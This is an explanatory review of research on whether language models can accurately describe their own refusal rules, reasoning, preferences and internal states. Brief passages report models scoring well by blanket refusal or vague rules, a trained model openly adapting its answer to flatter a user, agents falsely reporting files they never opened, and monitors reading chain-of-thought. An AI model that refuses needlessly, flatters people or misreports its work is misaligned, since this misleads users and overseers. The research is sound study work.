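The simulatability test avoids this problem by using the same 400 requests every time, so it is better evidence, but it doesn't show what Gemini learned from the rules. A list of extreme exclusions could have helped simply by revealing that Llama accepts most borderline requests. The researchers could check this by telling Gemini only how often Llama refuses. If Gemini then predicted nearly as well, the rules would contain little useful information beyond the refusal rate.

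The way the jury worked encouraged narrow rules. At first, the researchers wanted jurors to estimate how likely a response was under a rule, as in the coin experiment. But the estimates barely varied between responses, and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of whether it fit the rule. So the researchers asked only whether the response complied with the rule. They regard this as the method's biggest limitation, because a response can comply with a rule that does nothing to predict it, as a soup recipe complies with a ban on explosives.

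The jurors also had instructions to answer "no" if a rule was irrelevant to the request, but they sometimes accepted irrelevant rules anyway. Llama's trained rule for requests about AI identity and human control excluded, among other things, instructions for hacking credit card systems. The jurors unanimously accepted this rule as consistent with a draft company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over the company's priorities.

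### Vague rules, blanket refusals and one-sided data

A model can also score well by stating a rule that gives the reader almost no information. In early runs, models often ended up reporting the same principle, such as "be safe", for every kind of request. That principle may be true of a model that follows its own idea of safety, but a user still can't tell which requests the model will refuse. The researchers responded by asking for concrete criteria and by grouping the requests into broader categories that overlapped less, so that each called for a different rule. They also meant the jury to help with this problem.

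Another easy way for a model to be consistent is to say it refuses all requests and then refuse them, but this makes it useless. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues rewarded the model for engaging with a request unless the stated rule required a refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instruction-following training.

These measures can't help if the training requests test only one side of a rule. If a model accepts all ten requests in a small training set, "I refuse instructions for violence" and "I refuse anything inappropriate" may both be consistent with its responses, so the more accurate one wouldn't score higher. The training set also needs requests that the model refuses, preferably similar to ones it accepts.

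Pres and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3-8B, which accepted most of their requests even before training. Its jury was almost unanimous from the first step, so training had little disagreement to reduce. The consistency score rose to about 0.8, much as Llama's had, but the rules barely improved Gemini's predictions. An evaluator who looked only at the consistency score would have judged the training a success for both models. The researchers recommend adding requests near the boundary but left this for later work.

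### Rare behavior, attacks and other models

The method can teach a model to describe only the behavior that appears during training. If a model misbehaves once in ten thousand requests, that misbehavior will probably not appear in a training set of 756. Scoring rules against the model's most probable response leaves out even more behavior, because a model that accepts a request 70% of the time and refuses it 30% would be scored as if it always accepted. Pres and colleagues note that comparing every sampled rule with every sampled response would capture more of the variation.

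They also didn't test the descriptions on inputs designed to make the model misbehave. They warn that the method may miss rare behaviors, which matters to anyone looking for ways around a model's safeguards. The experiments used single responses from 8-billion-parameter models, so they don't show whether a large agent could learn to describe what it does over a long task.

The researchers also did not test whether Llama's rules predict Llama better than they predict another model. This test would be easy to run, since Gemini could use Llama's rules to predict Qwen's responses and Qwen's rules to predict Llama's. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar comparison on models without special training, replacing each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations produced slightly higher gains, by 0.017 to 0.043. Llama's gain of 0.81 shows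 that its rules became useful, but without such a test we can't tell how much of what they describe is specific to Llama.

### Explaining single answers

Other researchers have trained models to explain individual answers, and these explanations are easier to check than general rules. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked models to name the word that had mattered most to an answer. They built the training examples by hiding each word of a text in turn and finding the one whose absence most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. An explanation counted as faithful if hiding the named word changed the answer.

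The share of faithful explanations from a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 12% to 30% on a task of judging whether short texts were positive or negative. Only 34% of the constructed examples passed this test themselves, since removing one word often doesn't change the answer. Training the models on correct answers to the task didn't produce the same improvement. The benefits carried over to other styles of explanation, such as rewriting the sentence to change the answer, though a few combinations of model and task got worse.

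A model can learn what influenced an answer and still leave it out of its explanation. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* by inserting extra words into questions and checking whether the answers changed. With ordinary training on labeled examples, two small models learned to predict which insertions would change their answers, and the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to above 0.66. But when asked to explain an answer, the models had difficulty mentioning the words they had correctly identified.

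Cheah and colleagues then rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as high as 0.66. The skill transferred to new sets of questions. It transferred only weakly from random words to a user's stated opinion, and in only one of the two models.

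*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* applies a similar idea to the reasoning a model writes before answering. Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. They rewarded reasoning that let another model correctly predict what the model would have answered without the cue. Before training, a monitor reading the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a set of logic questions caught 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer. After training, the monitor caught 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

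One of their examples shows that training can make a model reveal its sycophancy in its reasoning without making it less sycophantic. A user who had eaten her husband's last donut asked whether this was morally unacceptable and suggested that it wasn't. The original model noted her opinion in its reasoning and agreed with her, but didn't say that the opinion had influenced its answer. The trained model reasoned that the act would usually count as unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to match her view, and gave the same answer as the original.

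The improvement was much smaller for other changes to the questions. When the changes were more varied, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, predictions improved by about two percentage points. Training on cues didn't help with these questions. It also did little for cues that argued against an answer, even when the training included them. In a large Qwen model, a score combining caught cases and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57% for cues against an answer, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of one.

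This training can change the behavior that a model is learning to explain, but the explanations don't always become outdated. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state how an answer would change if part of the input were removed. The researchers based the correct explanations on the model's behavior before training and never updated them. They penalized the model for drifting from that behavior, but it still drifted somewhat.

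When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the trained model usually gave the one that fit its new behavior. It did so 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with a hint, 82% on judgments of personal conflicts, and 63% on refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, its explanations fit the old behavior better. This result is more encouraging than Blandfort and Pawar's for Llama, where the trained version partly described its predecessor. A developer may not need to measure a model again after every small change if its behavior changes slowly enough.

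### Training on mistaken forecasts

A model's estimate of its success must be compared with the outcome as well as with its action. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt a task and predict, before seeing the result, whether it had succeeded. Attempts with wrong predictions counted for more in training, and at the standard setting they counted double. The training rewarded only performance on the task, so any improvement in the predictions was a side effect.

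The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on science questions. Of the questions it predicted it would answer correctly, it got 75% wrong before ordinary training and 34% wrong afterward. This share fell largely because the model got more answers right. A model that always predicts success becomes less overconfident whenever it improves at the task, even if it learns nothing about itself.

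With extra weight on wrong predictions, the share fell to 21% at the best setting. Average accuracy on the validation questions was less than three percentage points higher than with ordinary training, so better answers probably don't explain the whole difference. But giving extra weight to every failure, whether or not the model had predicted it, lowered the share to 25%. Most of the benefit on these questions therefore came from giving failures extra weight, and using the model's predictions added a little more.

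In longer conversations with a simulated user, putting too much weight on wrong predictions also made the model's predictions uninformative. When Zhang and colleagues added their highest weight to a standard reinforcement learning method, the share of failures among predicted successes fell from 5.3% to 2.5%, but the model was predicting failure almost every time.

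## Does an accurate self-description show that a model can observe itself?

Training made Llama's rules about refusing much more accurate, but the improvement doesn't show that Llama had observed anything about itself. If a model correctly predicts that it will drop its answer when a particular user objects, it could have made that prediction in four ways.

| Source of the prediction | How the model reaches it | What happens under an unfamiliar kind of pressure |
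|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | AI assistants usually give in on questions like this | It is right only if the model behaves like other assistants |
| A record | The log shows that it gave in to similar objections | It is right only if the new pressure works like the old |
| A stored fact | Training left it with the fact that it gives in on legal questions | It stays the same, even if the behavior changes |
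| Monitoring | It detects the uncertainty that will make it give in | It can change with the behavior, if the monitoring still works |

Only monitoring would give the model evidence that isn't in any text an outside reader could see. Researchers often call such monitoring introspection, though they disagree about what counts as introspection.

Accuracy alone doesn't show where a self-description came from. General knowledge probably explains much of what untrained models say about themselves, since their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behavior about as well as their answers to questions about "you".

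### What counts as introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a lenient definition, under which a self-description is introspective if it correctly describes something inside the model that helped cause the description. In one of their examples, a Google Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then, describing its creative process, claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. The model had no way to do that, so they attributed the account to imitation of human writers.

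They did accept a different example. They set the sampling temperature, had Gemini write a sentence about elephants, and asked it to judge from the sentence whether the temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the answer by changing the sentence Gemini was judging.

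Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected that this definition would count a person who learns of their own fever from a thermometer as introspecting, even though anyone else could read the same thermometer. They argue that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

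A repeat of the temperature experiment tested four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a sentence they had been told to make crazy and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their answers about their own temperature were no more accurate than chance, and no more accurate than other models' answers based on the same sentences.

Temperature is an especially hard test because software applies it after the network has computed its scores for the next word, so there may be nothing inside the network to observe. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether models can observe their own computations. The thermometer example still shows why a causal link isn't enough for privileged access.

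### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reported early evidence of privileged access. They trained models to predict simple features of their own short responses. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its hypothetical response. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

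The researchers trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behavior, then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behavior. They tested both on new sets of prompts. If Llama's only source of information about itself were the examples, GPT-4o, a more capable model, should have predicted Llama's behavior at least as well as Llama did. They also ran the comparison with the two models' roles swapped.

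| Model being predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behavior leveled off at about 35%.

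Stored facts about past behavior can't easily explain a second result. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behavior, but they didn't train it on any new predictions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

The ability was limited. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, scored 76.5%.

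Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its response internally and then extracts the requested feature. This would explain why it can predict one word but not a whole story. It would also be privileged access, though not a very useful kind, because anyone can find the word by running the model.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) discusses another explanation, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. Every model is most similar to itself, so it could have an advantage in predicting itself without any special mechanism for self-observation. Lindsey thinks that models do have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but that these experiments don't show that models are aware of how they process information.

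Later tests have mostly found a small advantage or none. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models from three families to answer questions about their own behavior. The models improved, but tests across models showed no consistent sign of privileged access. Frontier models without this training failed even on simple cases. In one math problem, a misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, yet the model predicted that its answer wouldn't change. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested whether models could predict which considerations their forecasts would depend on. Models were only about one percentage point better at this for their own forecasts than for another model's.

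Guo and colleagues found a clearer advantage. They trained a second model to explain the first model's behavior, and it was still less accurate than the first model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes from such mixed results that privileged access is possible on certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Can a model describe preferences it learned only from examples?

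Predicting a response doesn't require knowing what produced it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether models could describe the preferences behind their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions for 100 characters, each facing a different choice. Macbeth, for example, was looking for a condo.

Each character had five random preference weights between −100 and +100, one for each feature of the options. The character chose the option with the higher score:

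score = sum of (preference weight × feature value)

Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of +80 and quiet a weight of −40, both measured from 0 to 1. (These weights are invented, and the other three features are left out.) A condo with 0.9 for light and 0.8 for quiet scores 72 − 32 = 40. A darker, noisier one with 0.6 for light and 0.1 for quiet scores 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth prefers it, which you wouldn't predict from common sense.

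The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. The researchers used each model's choices between new options to infer the weights it had learned. In separate contexts, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each feature. The table shows the correlations between the reported and inferred weights.

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | .10 | −.01 |
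| After learning from choices | .54 | .50 |
| After also seeing correct reports for other characters | .74 | .75 |

The low correlations for the original models rule out common sense as the main explanation. The trained models also couldn't infer the weights from a record of their choices, because their context contained no such record. But training might have taught them both to choose as Macbeth would and to say "quiet counts against it" when asked about Macbeth's preferences. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting.

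*Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) named a way that a model can describe itself accurately without introspection. In causal bypassing, training creates a preference and the model's description of it separately, whereas in genuine introspection, training creates the preference and the preference causes the description. For example, a model trained to take risks might store the fact that it takes risks, and keep saying so even if it stopped taking them. To rule this out, researchers need to change the preference without directly changing the description, which ordinary training can't guarantee.

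In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tested preferences they hadn't put into the models, such as which cereal a model would choose for Jean Valjean. Training on correct reports about the original characters raised the correlations from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers hadn't trained the models on these new choices, so the training couldn't have stored facts about them. But common sense could again explain the result, because a model can choose a sensible cereal and give sensible reasons without observing how it chose. Testing an outside reader with the same training would help separate common sense from self-observation.

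### Could the model be relying on cues in the input?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The model must use internal information that can't be recovered from the input, and it must represent something about its own processing instead of just using it. A model that labels a review as positive uses its internal states, but that doesn't show it has observed them.

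Singh and colleagues found that some apparent successes failed the first condition. In one earlier experiment, a model predicted how strongly it held a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contained a false alternative, such as Rome. The original researchers had calculated the correct answers from the model's internal activity and sorted them into three categories. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the names, such as France and Rome, scored 50%, so the task didn't require access to the model's internal activity.

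They also reexamined Lindsey's best-known experiment. Lindsey added a numerical pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". It sometimes did. Morris and Plunkett considered this the only experiment that effectively ruled out causal bypassing, since a pattern for capital letters shouldn't directly make a model talk about injections. (They later added a note that even this might not avoid the problem.)

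Singh and colleagues suspected that models were detecting something unusual without identifying it as an injection. They added trials that left the model's internal activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often misidentified these prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, which might have done better.

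Lederman and Mahowald (2026) conclude in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect an anomaly but can't identify the injected concept. Singh and colleagues conclude only that current evidence is insufficient to show whether models can introspect. They also doubt that accuracy could ever settle the question. A simple rule could accurately print "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number passed a threshold, without any understanding of what the number meant. Researchers therefore also need to look at how the network produces its answer.

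### Looking for a shared cause inside the network

If a preference causes both a choice and its description, some of the same parts of the network should contribute to both. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested this by repeating the experiment with fictional characters on Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights are public.

Qwen learned to choose as intended before it learned to describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but only 0.25 with its own descriptions. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to describe preferences.

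A network processes text in a series of layers, and the later version of Qwen also stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this made the preferences available to parts of the network that could already put such information into words. Tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, supported this idea. The model described its preferences poorly when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

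The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Each pair learned the preferences of one new character, with one model starting from the early version of Qwen and the other from the late version. Both chose well, but only the model built on the late version described its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to choosing and to describing. They then measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

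The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate describers and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Inaccurate describers needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

This is better evidence against causal bypassing than accuracy alone, because it suggests that choices and descriptions depend partly on the same learned information. It doesn't show that the model monitors its choices as it makes them, because a single stored preference could guide the choice in one conversation and the description in another. All the accurate describers in this comparison came from the late version of Qwen, so the similarity score may partly reflect other differences between the two versions.

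Researchers can't yet use the method to decide whether to trust a particular model. Similarity scores for accurate describers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a model one standard deviation below their average would score 0.08, the same as the average inaccurate describer. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose self-descriptions are true but not caused by its actual preferences.

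### Training a model to report its internal states

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report internal states that researchers can measure exactly. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are. Geiping chose the term to avoid disputes about introspection, and doesn't require the model to have a separate mechanism for monitoring itself.

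Many of the questions were about routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. The text doesn't show which experts each token went to. Geiping asked, for example, which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". Geiping read the correct answer from the network as it processed the conversation and trained the model to give that answer. The software measured the answers again at each training step, so the model wasn't learning to describe an outdated version of itself.

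The main tests used LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small model with 32 experts per layer. For comparison, Geiping used a lookup table that gave the most common answer for the same token and layer, regardless of the rest of the text.

| What the model had to report | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| The expert at another rank, such as third | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
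| The leading expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Its strongest prediction that did not come next | Under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain its prediction was | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| The layer at which its prediction settled | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

A model trained only to name the highest-ranked expert was right 70.5% of the time, and 62.5% of the time on questions that the lookup table got wrong. So it must have used more than each token's usual routing. But it did not learn the leading expert's share, and its reports of when a prediction settled were barely better than the table's.

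When a layer scores two experts almost equally, tiny rounding differences can change which one it chooses, even if the text is identical. In these near ties, the trained model could name one of the two experts but only guessed which one the layer had used. This suggests that it reconstructed the routing scores approximately and didn't detect the layer's final choice.

The lookup table is also a weak measure of what an outsider could predict, because another model could learn to predict routing from the whole text. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trained models to report other internal signals, recommends a comparison with such a model for its own experiment. Geiping's results show that models can learn to report hidden facts about their processing, but without this comparison they don't show how large an advantage the models have over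 an outsider with the same training.

### Does it matter where an accurate description comes from?

If people can check a model's self-description against a record, it often doesn't matter how the model arrived at the description. For example, if a model's estimate of how often it gives in to pushback matches the log, a company can use the figure whether the model counted, remembered or guessed.

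Where a self-description comes from matters more when people want it because they can't check what it describes. Atkinson and colleagues give examples such as behavior too rare to observe reliably and claims about purely internal reasoning. In these cases, accuracy in earlier tests helps only if whatever made the model accurate still works in the new case.

Two models can predict their own refusals equally well by different methods, and their test scores won't reveal the difference. Suppose each correctly predicts whether it will refuse a request in 95 of 100 tests. One recalls a stored fact that it refuses to help with weapons, while the other uses the internal signal that triggers its refusals. A user then words a weapons request so unusually that the signal fails in both models, and both comply. The first model would still have predicted a refusal, but the second could have correctly predicted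 that it would comply.

Monitoring wouldn't make the second model reliable in every new situation, because unusual inputs could also disrupt the monitoring. When Geiping changed the routing, trained models could often still report it better than chance, but not when a random expert replaced the highest-ranked one. A model with the right information may also give a false report, as agents did about files they hadn't opened. Geiping found that learning to report internal states didn't change models' honesty much.

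Developers can get some evidence about where a model's self-description comes from without looking inside the network. They can change the model's behavior without teaching it a new description, then check whether its description changes too. Binder and colleagues did this with short responses. If the description stays the same, it is probably a stored fact, but if it changes, causal bypassing could still be the reason.

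Morris and Plunkett argue that descriptions caused by the state they describe could, in principle, remain accurate in situations that training never covered. Researchers could test this with models like those built by Atkinson and colleagues. They would select models that describe familiar choices equally well but differ in how much internal processing their choices and descriptions share, then compare how accurately the models describe unfamiliar choices. If the models with more shared processing were more accurate, evidence about how a description was produced would give people a reason to trust some descriptions they can't check directly.
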